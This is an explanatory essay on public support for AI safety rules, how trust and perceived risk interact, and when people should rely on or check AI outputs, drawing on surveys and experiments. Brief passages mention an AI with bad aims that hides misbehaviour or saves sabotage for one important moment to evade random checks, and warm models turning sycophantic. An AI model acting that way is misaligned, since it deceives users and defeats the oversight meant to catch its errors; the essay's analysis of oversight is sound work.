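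Support for safety standards is so widespread that it must include many people who aren't afraid of extinction, as well as people who trust the developers. In Quinnipiac's poll, a quarter of respondents were not very concerned about human survival or not concerned at all, so at least 11% of the sample must have supported standards despite having little or no such concern. Another question found that 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies. At least 10% of the sample, or more than two in five of those who trusted the leaders, must also have supported independent standards.

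The most trusting group in these polls is the most intensive AI users in Anthropic's survey, the roughly 6% of Americans who used AI every day both at work and at home. They trusted every institution in the survey, including AI companies, more than the general public did, and were much less inclined to slow or stop AI development. But 74% of them wanted the government involved, about the same as the 71% of all respondents. They were also less worried than the public about every harm listed, so their view is closer to high trust and low perceived danger than to judging AI both trustworthy and dangerous.

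### Predicting support from trust and perceived risk

In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed answers that 1,098 US adults gave in mid-2023. They measured trust in AI, in its developers and in government separately. Their measure of trust in AI was the average of people's trust in chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI. The four statements on risk were that AI was likely to cause human extinction, and that it might harm the respondent, people in the US and future generations.

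They used these answers to predict two kinds of support. One was for slowing AI development through public campaigns and regulation. The other was for banning smarter-than-human AI, the data centres that could train it, and sentient AI. The table shows how many standard deviations support changes when one predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same:

| Predictor | Slowing down, without risk in the model | Slowing down, with risk | Bans, without risk in the model | Bans, with risk |
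|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.16 | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | | +0.49 | | +0.59 |

The coefficients mostly have the expected signs, and perceived risk matters much more than any kind of trust. Adding perceived risk to the model cuts the coefficients for trust in AI by at least half, so people who trust AI oppose restrictions largely because they also tend to see less risk in it. Someone who trusts AI but still sees a lot of risk doesn't have that reason to oppose restrictions.

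On its own, trust in government had almost no correlation with support for slowing AI down (about −0.05). It predicted more support only when comparing people with similar trust in AI and AI companies. Two of the three questions used to measure it asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which is closer to competence than to general trust. When Bullock and colleagues used only the question that mentioned trust, both coefficients in the full model fell to +0.08.

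What does this imply for people who hold both views? The coefficients can be turned into predicted support on the survey's scale from 1 to 7. Here "high" and "low" mean one standard deviation above and below average, and trust in companies and government is average:

| Trust in AI | Perceived risk | Support for slowing down | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| High | High | 5.3 | 5.4 |
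| Low | Low | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| High | Low | 3.7 | 3.5 |

On these figures, people who hold both views would want restrictions almost as much as people who fear AI and don't trust it. This result is predicted rather than measured in the group itself, and it relies on Bullock and colleagues' assumption that trust reduces support for restrictions by the same amount however much risk a person sees. To test that assumption, they would have needed an interaction term, which multiplies each person's trust by their perceived risk and shows whether the effect of trust changes with perceived risk.

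The survey data are public and could support such a test. Trust in AI and perceived risk correlated at about −0.43, so if the answers roughly follow a bell curve, about 18% of the sample, or about 200 people, were above the median on both. A sample of 1,098 should be enough to detect an interaction of about 0.06 standard deviations, which is only a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. The test would still be about trust in general rather than benevolence.

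### Wanting rules and wanting a slowdown

Other researchers have found that trust does not reduce support for regulation. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. On average, respondents rated their agreement that AI requires regulation at 5.28 out of 7. People who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it as more of an opportunity. Support was also slightly higher among people with high trust in technology firms (+0.13) or in government (+0.12), but neither difference was statistically significant.

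Lundgren and Tallberg didn't ask about trust in AI itself, and they measured risk on one scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk". As with Pew's question about concern and excitement, the midpoint could mean either strong mixed views or indifference. People at the midpoint supported regulation the least, 0.21 points below those who saw mainly opportunity. This suggests that many of them were indifferent, but the scale can't distinguish them from any people with strong mixed views.

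*Public Expectations for Food and Drug Administration Approval* (Carmona Clavijo, Nong and colleagues, 2026) found that trust and demand for oversight rose together. In 2023, the researchers asked 982 US adults to imagine a doctor using an AI tool to look for eye damage caused by diabetes. Two thirds said it was fairly or very true that approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, was important to them. Each extra point of comfort with the tool on a four-point scale multiplied the odds of caring about approval by 1.44, though the researchers had expected more comfortable people to care less. For someone who started with a 67% chance of saying approval was important, that would raise the chance to about 75%. Comfort with private companies making the tool multiplied the odds by 1.38, and comfort with hospitals making it by 1.60.

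There are two reasons not to read too much into this. People rated how true each statement was for them, a format prone to agreement bias. They may also have been comfortable because they assumed that the FDA would approve any tool their doctor used. In that case, their trust was partly in the regulator, and removing the regulator would reduce it. The study didn't include perceived risk, so it doesn't test the mixed group either.

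The results conflict less than they seem to, because the questions covered different kinds of oversight. In the study by Bullock and colleagues, trust in AI reduced support for slowing development and banning some kinds of AI. In the other two, researchers asked about regulation in general or approval of a particular tool, and trust didn't reduce support. Both patterns appeared among Anthropic's most intensive users, who were less keen on a slowdown but just as keen on government involvement. However, these surveys also differ in their dates, countries and measures of trust, so a single survey with both kinds of question would be a much better test.

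Political views may also affect support for oversight. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on people's political alignment and on whether they thought existing policy was adequate. In the FDA study, Republicans' odds of considering approval important were less than half those of Democrats. But Lundgren and Tallberg found no clear link between left-right ideology and support for regulating AI.

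### Matching oversight to the harm

People who think an AI means well but could do serious harm have reason to want different kinds of oversight for different dangers. The last column of this table shows how much of the case for each kind remains if the AI really does mean well:

| Route to harm | Most direct oversight | What remains if the AI means well |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Review of outputs by someone who can spot mistakes | Nearly all. It can admit doubts but can't report mistakes it hasn't noticed. |
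| Misuse | Limits on who can use dangerous capabilities, and monitoring of those who do | Most. It can refuse obvious requests, but users can deceive it. |
| Bad aims | Evaluation by outside experts, before and after release | Little, but evaluation is one of the main ways to find out whether it means well. |
| Scale | Limits on deployment, such as where and how fast companies can introduce it | Nearly all. Each use can be harmless while the total is not. |
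| Dependence | Limits on use in schools or by children, and regular practice without AI | Most. It can encourage people to practise, but they may not want to. |

Trusting an AI's aims therefore removes most of the case for oversight in only one row, and the public's main fears are in the others. Among Anthropic's respondents, 64% worried about job losses and 56% about people becoming unable to think for themselves. They also mentioned criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue". Anthropic treated good behaviour and access as separate matters when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview.

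Even in the row on bad aims, trust doesn't justify ending evaluation. Suppose someone is 95% sure that an AI means well, and thinks that an AI with bad aims would have a one in five chance of causing a disaster. They should then put the chance of disaster from bad aims at 1%, which may be far too high if many people could die. Their confidence may also come from earlier evaluations, so if testing stops, they have less reason to be confident about the next version.

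Good reasons to trust an AI's aims can still reduce the work of oversight, because reviewers can look for ordinary mistakes and spend less time looking for sabotage. If an AI makes honest mistakes in 1% of its outputs, a reviewer who checks 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Random checks work much less well against an AI that hides its bad behaviour or saves it for a single important moment.

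Many people want someone to review an AI's outputs even when they accept that it is competent. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that in a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 81% of Americans wanted both AI and a human doctor to read medical scans, even if the AI had proved more accurate, while 3% wanted AI alone. Quinnipiac computer scientist Brian O'Neill thought this reflected a lack of trust in AI. It could also be a sensible preference, since each can catch the other's mistakes. If the AI misses 2% of tumours and the doctor misses 5%, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 0.1%. The benefit is smaller if they find the same tumours difficult, or if the doctor stops looking carefully because the AI is usually right.

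### Could rules make people less careful?

A doctor who relaxes because an AI is usually right is an example of risk compensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American car safety rules had saved few lives overall, because drivers who felt safer drove more dangerously and put pedestrians at greater risk. But Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that wearing seat belts reduced deaths, and they found no significant sign that drivers had become more reckless.

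The nearest evidence for AI concerns certification labels. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a study in which such labels increased people's trust in AI and willingness to use it. The effects were stronger when the stakes were high, which is also when misplaced trust does the most damage. But being more willing to use a certified system is reasonable if certification makes it safer, and the finding doesn't show that people check its answers less. Dorsch and Deroy's experiment with the label "trustworthy" suggests that a reassuring word alone may have little effect.

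Users might have to become much more careless to cancel out the benefit of a rule. Suppose an AI makes 10 serious errors in every 10,000 answers, and users check 60% of the answers and catch every error in those, so four errors get through. If a rule halves the number of errors, users would have to cut their checking from 60% to 20% before four got through again. But if they checked as carefully as before and used the AI twice as much, four errors would also get through. Greater use may therefore matter more than carelessness, though it also brings more of the AI's benefits.

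Risk compensation is mainly a problem where safety depends on users' care, as with error and dependence. Limits on access to hacking tools work whether or not ordinary users feel protected. Where users need to stay careful, regulators can require labels listing what a certificate doesn't cover. Researchers could test whether certification makes users less careful by telling a random half of users that an assistant is certified, planting errors in its answers, and counting how many each group catches.

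### Support that costs nothing

People can tell a pollster they support safety standards without having to accept the drawbacks. The standards might raise prices or delay useful products and new treatments. These drawbacks could matter to the public, since 48% of Anthropic's respondents put curing diseases among their three greatest hopes for AI.

Some pollsters do mention a drawback when they ask about AI standards. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported standards even if these slowed AI development. But most people may have seen a slowdown as an extra benefit rather than a drawback, since most respondents in the AP-NORC poll that same month thought AI was developing too fast.

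Experiments that force people to choose give a better answer. Lundgren and Tallberg showed each person nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. Each proposal aimed to protect safety or strengthen innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. Because the researchers varied these features at random, they could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

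People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if its aim was safety, and about 3 points more likely if it gave control to government rather than companies. People who saw AI as riskier preferred safety more strongly. Those with high trust in technology companies still slightly preferred government control.

This shows that people put safety first when they can't have everything, but the preference isn't overwhelming. When people rated each proposal separately, those aimed at safety scored only 0.22 points higher on a seven-point scale. People also gave up nothing real by choosing safety. A stricter test would ask them to choose between an assistant that independent experts have tested and a cheaper or more capable one that hasn't had such testing, and then give them the one they picked.

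Survey respondents can say they support rules without giving anything up, which is a bigger problem for measuring how many people want rules than for comparing groups. If everyone overstates their support by about the same amount, the difference between people who hold both views and everyone else will remain. But when 86% of people say yes, there is little room for groups to differ, so researchers need questions that make people rank their options or give something up.

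### A pause, targeted rules or neither

People who want a pause in AI development can argue that if even people who like AI think it could be catastrophic, there is a strong case for waiting until someone has shown it to be safe. A person can also consistently keep using today's assistant and oppose building a much more powerful one. The bans in the study by Bullock and colleagues were on future systems of that kind. Ortutay and Sanders report that leaders of companies building the most advanced models have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up.

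Most people seem willing to accept a pause in AI development, but fewer prefer it when they can choose something milder. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, just under two thirds of US adults supported an immediate pause until developers had proved that advanced AI was safe. Nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so more than a third must have supported both. When Quinnipiac made people choose one of four options, only 30% chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

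Supporters of targeted rules can point to what people choose when given several options. Legal liability came first in Anthropic's list, well ahead of slowing development. Privacy and child safety were the only two of eight areas where most people wanted more than a minimal role for government. These choices fit the mixed judgement well, because someone who values AI but fears particular harms has reason to want rules against those harms and to keep the rest of what AI offers.

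Anthropic has a commercial interest in this reading, since targeted rules would let it keep building and selling AI. It has proposed mandatory independent safety tests for the most advanced models and government power to block or recall dangerous ones. Targeted rules could fail if AI changes faster than regulators can write them, which is one reason to want a slowdown as well.

Others would not restrict AI adoption. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in New Mexico, told Ortutay and Sanders that AI was wonderful for certain uses but that people would overuse it and become lazy. Still, the speed of its development didn't bother her. People like Opp may prefer to manage the risks themselves, and some evidence suggests they can. Anthropic found that people were more willing to involve AI in the parts of their jobs they thought it did well. Rules could take away that choice and delay benefits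 that people want. President Trump has also objected that slowing down would help China.

The case for letting people decide for themselves is strongest when the user is the one at risk, as with an adult who may come to depend on a chatbot. It is much weaker for the harms of misuse and scale, which fall on other people. A person can refuse to use AI and still lose money to a fraudster who uses it, or lose a job to a company that does. Heavy users support government involvement as much as everyone else does, even though they have the most reason to want their own use left alone.

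## How far to rely on an AI judged well-meaning but dangerous

Someone who judges an AI both well-meaning and dangerous still has to decide what to use it for and how carefully to check it. Neither judgement is enough to decide this, since an AI's answers can be wrong despite its good intentions or correct despite the danger that criminals will misuse it.

Deference means accepting an AI's judgement in place of one's own, or letting the AI act on it. Suppose an assistant reads an invoice and concludes that it is genuine. Whether a bookkeeper should believe this depends on how accurately the assistant judges invoices compared with her. Whether she should let it pay the invoice also depends on how much money she could lose and whether the bank could get it back. She can be fairly sure that the invoice is genuine and still insist on approving the payment herself.

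Believing an AI's claims differs from letting it act only if someone can check the claims before acting on them. If the bookkeeper pays every invoice the assistant calls genuine, the assistant is in effect making the payments.

### Deferring to human experts

Philosophers developed most of the arguments about deference by thinking about human experts. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that a traditional ideal of rationality, thinking for oneself, is unrealistic because nobody has the time, training and ability to examine the evidence for everything they believe. Hardwig himself believed in relativity but couldn't follow the mathematics. He argued that a layperson has a good reason to believe something if she has good reason to think that an expert has good reasons to believe it. In a case like relativity, her reason is evidence that the physicist has done the necessary work,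 rather than evidence about physics itself.

Hardwig concluded that being rational sometimes means refusing to think for oneself. A patient who overrules a cardiologist after an evening's reading replaces a better-informed opinion with a less informed one. She can ask other doctors about the cardiologist, but then she depends on those doctors too.

Linda Zagzebski went further in a 2012 book about epistemic authorities, meaning people or things whose judgement someone should let replace her own. *Epistemic Authority*, Baril's review of the book, explains its "preemption" thesis, which holds that an authority's belief replaces a person's other reasons rather than adding to them. A patient who accepts a doctor as an authority on rashes should stop counting her own guess. She is justified in this by her conscientious judgement that beliefs taken from the doctor will survive her later reflection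 better than beliefs she works out herself. Zagzebski thinks even thermometers and satellite navigation can be authorities, so an AI wouldn't need a mind to qualify. But someone who believes something because an authority told her so has to trust its sincerity as well as its accuracy.

The main argument for preemption is the authority's track record. Suppose an AI is right about 95% of yes-or-no questions, a user is right about 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 23% of the questions, and the AI will be right in 83% of those disagreements. If the user overrules the AI whenever she feels strongly, she will do worse than if she always deferred to it, unless she tends to feel strongly in the few cases where she is right.

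The rival "total evidence" view treats an authority's judgement as a weighty reason that a person should combine with her own reasons. In most disagreements this gives the same result as preemption, because the AI's opinion outweighs the user's. The two views differ when the user knows something the AI doesn't, for instance that the supplier on the invoice closed last month. If preemption is taken literally, she should set that fact aside. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) calls preemption a "Hobbesian approach" and argues that it has problematic results.

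Defenders of preemption can reply that the closure is a reason to stop treating the AI as an authority on this invoice. The reply is fair, but it brings the two views close together, because the user has to keep her own reasons in mind to know when the AI has stopped being an authority.

Baril doubts that deference suits moral and religious questions, because understanding one's own reasons may be part of living well. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to forgive a friend might get good advice but miss out on that understanding by just following it.

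### AI as an epistemic authority

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that some AI systems already qualify as epistemic authorities, because authority depends on being more reliable than the user and not on having beliefs. But he thinks that three standard objections to preemption are stronger for AI than for human experts:

- An authority may overlook something a layperson knows. When an AI has an excellent record, users may assume that it has already considered their reasons.
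- Deference can keep people loyal to bad authorities. An AI can also influence what its users see, and it lacks the signs of failure, such as hesitation, that might give a human expert away.
- People who give up their own reasons may get none in return. A doctor who accepts an unexplained diagnosis from an AI no longer has any medical grounds for it.

Lange's point about hesitation fits an image classifier better than a current chatbot, which can express doubt and show its reasoning. But *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that showing reasoning can make people see a chatbot as superior and defer to it.

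Lange prefers a total evidence view. He would have people defer to a recognised AI authority by default, but withhold or reconsider deference when the question is outside the area where the AI has been validated, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or the user has reasons that the AI plausibly didn't consider. Because people would still defer in every other case, his view is closer to preemption with exceptions than its name suggests.

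*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* proposes a different condition, that people understand well enough what the technology can and can't do. A calculator easily meets this condition. A general chatbot meets it for some tasks, such as rewording an email, but its users often can't tell where its competence ends.

None of Lange's four conditions covers how much harm a mistake could do. The conditions suit his subject, which is belief, but they aren't enough for deciding whether to let an AI act. An AI could satisfy all four and still be too dangerous to leave in charge of a payment system, if one payment in a thousand could bankrupt the firm.

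### Vigilance and calibration

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) sets out the theory behind the Chinese survey's "vigilant trust", which is that people have mental defences against misinformation. Vigilance is compatible with trust and is the opposite only of blind trust. For example, people walking down a crowded street trust strangers not to bump into them, but they also watch where others are going and pay more attention to anyone who looks absent-minded or aggressive.

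According to Sperber and colleagues, a reliable informant has to be both competent and benevolent. They consider deception the bigger problem between people, because other people are wrong about as often as we are but often have different interests. With an AI that really is benevolent, honest mistakes become the bigger problem.

Ideally, trust would vary with the topic and the circumstances. That takes effort, so people often rely on general impressions. Sperber and colleagues cite a study in which people rated the trustworthiness of faces. Ratings made after a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit, although such quick impressions probably have no basis.

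Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, a review from 2004, describe three properties of well-placed trust in machines:

- Calibration means that trust matches what the machine can do.
- Resolution means that trust changes as much as the machine's capability does. Someone who trusts a 70% accurate system nearly as much as a 99% accurate one has poor resolution.
- Specificity means that trust attaches to a particular function at a particular time, such as reading printed invoices but not handwritten ones.

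People can trust automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. By contrast, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

Trusting people can still be careful. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on complacency about automation noticed 53.4% of its failures in one condition, while people who scored low noticed 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation.

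Lee and See also report that trust based on someone's motives is less fragile than trust based only on their performance. This is useful in a marriage but could be harmful with an AI, because a user convinced that the AI means well may keep trusting it after failures that should have made her check its work more.

Calibration in Lee and See's sense compares trust with capability. For a dangerous AI, reliance also has to reflect how much harm its failures could cause. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure skilled use of generative AI, similarly notes that a high or low trust score doesn't show that a user has good judgement. Users show good judgement when their trust changes with evidence of performance and their actions suit the risk of the task.

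### When a check is worth its cost

One simple rule is to skip a check only when the burden of doing it exceeds the expected loss it would prevent. For each kind of error, that loss is the chance of the error multiplied by the share of such errors the check would catch and by the loss each one causes. The total is the sum across all kinds of error.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 invoice decisions, an AI makes 40 errors that cost 1 each and one that costs 300, while a person makes 100 errors that cost 1 each. Checking the AI costs 0.03 per decision, catches half of its small errors and prevents 90% of the large loss.

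| Who decides | Small errors | Large loss | Checking | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 40 | 300 | 0 | 340 |
| Person alone | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| AI with checks | 20 | 30 | 30 | 80 |

The AI makes 41 errors and the person makes 100, so the AI is better at judging whether an invoice is genuine. But letting it act unchecked is the most expensive option and costs more than three times as much as relying on the person.

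Per decision, the check prevents an expected loss of 0.02 from small errors (0.04 × 0.5 × 1) and 0.27 from the large one (0.001 × 0.9 × 300), which together are almost ten times its cost. If the AI made only small errors, checking would cost more than it saved.

The ranking depends on the size of the rare loss and the share of it that the check catches:

| Rare loss | Share caught | AI alone | AI with checks | Person alone | Cheapest |
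|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 50 | 51 | 100 | AI alone |
| 300 | 90% | 340 | 80 | 100 | AI with checks |
| 300 | 80% | 340 | 110 | 100 | Person |
| 1,000 | 90% | 1,040 | 150 | 100 | Person |
| 1,000 | 98% | 1,040 | 70 | 100 | AI with checks |

With a 90% catch rate, the average total loss is lowest with the AI alone when the rare loss is below about 11, with the checked AI from there up to 500, and with the person above 500. For a rare loss of 300, the check has to catch at least 83% of the errors that cause it for the checked AI to do better than the person. That may be hard, because those errors may not be obvious. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) notes that early checks catch the obvious errors, while deeper checking requires more demanding work, such as redoing a calculation or consulting an expert.

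*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves a similar result for AI agents that act on stored information. An agent should act without checking when little is at stake, and should not act at all when so much is at stake that an imperfect check can't make acting safe enough. Checking is worthwhile only between these extremes. Suppose the information has a 2% chance of being wrong and the check gives the right verdict 90% of the time. Even if checking takes no time or effort, it is useful only if a mistake would be between about 6 and 440 times as bad as not acting.

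Timing matters too. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) models a chain of AI agents in which each one checks what it receives before adding its own work. For a given step, a stronger check is worth its extra cost only if

extra cost ≤ λ(1 − *g*)μ × (increase in catch rate)

Here λ is the loss from an error, μ is the chance that the incoming work is already wrong, and *g* is the chance that the agent introduces a new error. If λ is 300, μ is 1% and the stronger check catches an extra 10% of errors, that check is worth up to 0.30 when *g* is zero, but only 0.15 when *g* is one half. A perfect check of the inputs cannot catch mistakes the agent makes afterwards, so a dangerous action needs a check just before it happens.

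Users can save money by checking selectively. In the invoice example, suppose the large loss can arise only from 100 payments that the bookkeeper can identify in advance, such as those to new suppliers. Checking only those costs 3 and brings the total down from 80 to about 71. Users can also start with a quick check and pay for a thorough one only if the result is unclear, as *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) describes. If accepting a wrong answer costs 100 times as much as the thorough check, a user should skip that check only when she is at least 99% sure the answer is right.

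An error costs less when it can be reversed. If a day's delay before each payment let the bank recover 80% of the large loss, the AI alone would cost 100, the same as the person, and the checked AI would cost 56, not counting any cost of the delay.

The rate of rare losses is the hardest number to estimate. If a large loss happens once in 1,000 decisions on average, there is a 37% chance of seeing none in the first 1,000. After 1,000 decisions without one, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000. So it may take a far longer track record to show that an AI is safe to leave unsupervised than to show that it is accurate.

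The example also favours the person by assuming that she never causes a large loss. If she caused one in every 3,000 decisions, her total would double to 200. Adding up expected losses treats one loss of 300 as no worse than 300 losses of 1, but a loss that would ruin someone should count for more than its amount. The totals should also include losses to people other than the user.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance in experiments

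*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Both definitions depend on whether the advice turned out to be right, so a person can over-rely by following a source she had good reason to believe.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their chatbot nearly always got wrong.

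In the first experiment, participants declined 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could consult it. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the second study, without money at stake, access to the AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

These results show that people will follow wrong advice with confidence, but not how often they get wrong advice in daily life. Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately used a weak model. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. Participants who had found chatbots reliable before had some reason to expect good answers here. Their mistake was to trust an answer about an obscure visual detail as much as one about something better documented, which is a lack of specificity in Lee and See's sense.

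Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave call a similar pattern "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny and let it override their own thinking. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their three experiments, in which 1,372 people solved reasoning problems and could consult an AI. Compared with having no AI, accurate advice improved people's performance and faulty advice worsened it. Consulting the AI raised their confidence even when its advice led them to wrong answers.

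Other research has found more under-reliance than over-reliance. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from AI. Teams failed to use a right answer available from an AI in 3.9% of the cases where they were wrong and could have got one, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they were right at first. Both rates are low, perhaps because these teams knew enough to judge the advice, whereas few people remember the colour of a uniform in a film.

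Agreement made both under-reliance and over-reliance more common. When one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, under-reliance rose to 64.5%. When the AIs agreed with each other on a wrong answer, over-reliance rose above 10%. Teams that were good at answering questions weren't reliably good at using AI. One strong team relied on it too little, and one weak team relied on it too much.

### Does a sense of danger change reliance?

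We might expect a person who thinks AI is dangerous to rely on it less, or at least more selectively. The experiments closest to testing this made the consequences of a wrong answer more serious without changing how dangerous the AI seemed.

In three of their experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one, and left their pay unchanged if they declined to answer. With money at stake, people asked the AI for advice less often (in one study 4.93 times out of six, down from 5.44, and in another 4.53, down from 5.27). Their answers became more accurate, but they still rarely declined to answer. In the study that reminded people of the stakes before every question, those with AI declined 8% of the time, up from 2%, while those without it declined 41% of the time.

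Participants would have lost less money if they had been even more cautious. In the second study, those who had AI and money at stake got 17% right and declined 2%. If those percentages cover all six questions, they lost about 38 cents each on average. People without AI lost about 8 cents, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025) found that higher stakes could make people worse at judging when to rely on an AI. Fifty-two people diagnosed a made-up bone disease in imaginary creatures, with advice from an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. For some, the disease was life-threatening and the possible bonus was £4.50, while for the others it was mild and the possible bonus was £1.50. The high-stakes group took longer to decide but made more wrong diagnoses when the AI was wrong. Median trust in the AI was the same in both groups.

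The two sets of results may differ because Marcoccia and colleagues let people decline. Johnson's participants had to choose a diagnosis, and someone who felt unsure under pressure may have found it easier to go along with the AI. But Johnson's study was small, and the high-stakes group didn't rate the diagnoses as any more important than the other group did, so the stakes may not have felt very different. The larger experiments are better evidence that higher stakes make people somewhat more careful, though not nearly careful enough.

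Research on health chatbots gives a better idea of how perceived risk affects people's plans. In *LLMs for health*, Beets, Jansen and colleagues (2026) asked 1,388 Dutch adults to imagine having a condition such as anaemia or an eating disorder and using a chatbot to ask about it or to summarise a letter. On scales from 1 to 5, perceived benefit averaged 3.65, perceived risk 3.54, and intention to use the chatbot 2.79.

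People's intention to use the chatbot depended much more on perceived benefits than on perceived risks. It rose by 0.51 standard deviations for each standard deviation of perceived benefit and fell by 0.16 for each standard deviation of perceived risk. On these figures, someone one standard deviation above average on both would be about 0.35 standard deviations more willing than average to use the chatbot. Beets and colleagues suggest that benefits such as quick answers are immediate, while some risks are distant or fall on other people.

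Their results also imply that perceived benefit and perceived risk were almost unrelated, with a correlation of about +0.04. Including benefit in the analysis only changed the coefficient for risk from −0.14 to −0.16, and the change would have been much larger if people who saw more benefit also saw clearly more or less risk. This fits prediction two, though for benefit rather than benevolence, and agreement bias could be hiding a negative link.

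Beets and colleagues measured what people said they would do in an imagined situation, and many participants had never had the condition. People who answer a questionnaire cautiously might act differently when they are worried about a lump. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) observed people using chatbots, although the medical scenarios were still invented. They gave 1,298 people in the UK either a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or a source of their own choice, and asked them to identify the underlying condition and decide what to do. They concluded that people were better off searching online or using their own judgement.

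These models are now old, but part of the problem lay with the users. Nature Asia (2026) reports that the researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information. Reliance should therefore depend on how accurate the person and the AI are together, because a model can score almost perfectly on a medical exam, where the question contains all the relevant facts, and still help little when a patient leaves out the important symptom.

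No study appears to have asked people how dangerous they think an AI is and then counted how often they followed its right and wrong answers. Beets and colleagues measured perceived risk but not behaviour. Bean and colleagues ran a trial that recorded what people did, but it wasn't about perceived risk. So we don't yet know whether people who judge an AI both trustworthy and dangerous rely on it any more carefully than others do.

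### Four mistakes and how to recognise them

Some people infer accuracy from kindness. The habit starts early. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, found that even three-year-olds preferred the testimony of a benevolent speaker to that of a malevolent one. This is a good defence against liars, but it doesn't help with a kind speaker who is wrong. With chatbots, warmth may even be a bad sign. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that such models also become more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. (Participants in the OmegaAI experiments made the opposite inference, from intelligence to good motives.)

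The mistake shows when someone's confidence in an answer changes with its tone and not its content. A user can test for it by asking for the same answer in a flat, impersonal style. Not everyone is susceptible. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports an experiment that varied a chatbot's warmth and how far it tailored its advice. Whichever version they talked to, between 38% and 44% of participants switched from approving an expert's proposal to rejecting it. Participants who trusted the chatbot's competence were more likely to rely on it.

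The opposite mistake is to reject sound answers because AI in general seems frightening. Of the five routes to serious harm, only error and bad aims give a reason to doubt what an AI says. Fear of mass unemployment, for example, is no reason to doubt a translation. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) links low trust to ignoring correct recommendations, and high trust to accepting incorrect ones. Someone who rejects answers out of general fear rejects right and wrong ones at about the same rate, or gives reasons that would apply to any answer from any AI. In the invoice example, refusing to use an AI that made only small errors would cost an extra 60 per 1,000 decisions. But people can have other good reasons to avoid AI, such as keeping up their own skills or not wanting to give its developer money.

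People can also worry about AI instead of checking its output. In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, 66% relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy and 56% had made mistakes at work because of AI, according to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*. Among Australian employees, the figures were 57% and 59%, according to Melbourne Business School. Yet HRD's *Australia lags in trust despite AI growing use* reports that 78% of Australians were concerned about negative outcomes from AI. These percentages describe different groups, so they don't show how many worried people failed to check. But students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) criticised AI for making things up and being weak at mathematics. The same students relied on it heavily, partly because asking a human expert was socially harder.

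This is almost the reverse of risk compensation, because these people feel exposed to the danger and still take no precautions. You can spot it by asking what they checked last week and which errors they found. Glancing at an answer's citations hardly counts as checking. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites experiments suggesting that access to sources can help people identify wrong answers, but that citations can also increase trust even when they barely support the claim.

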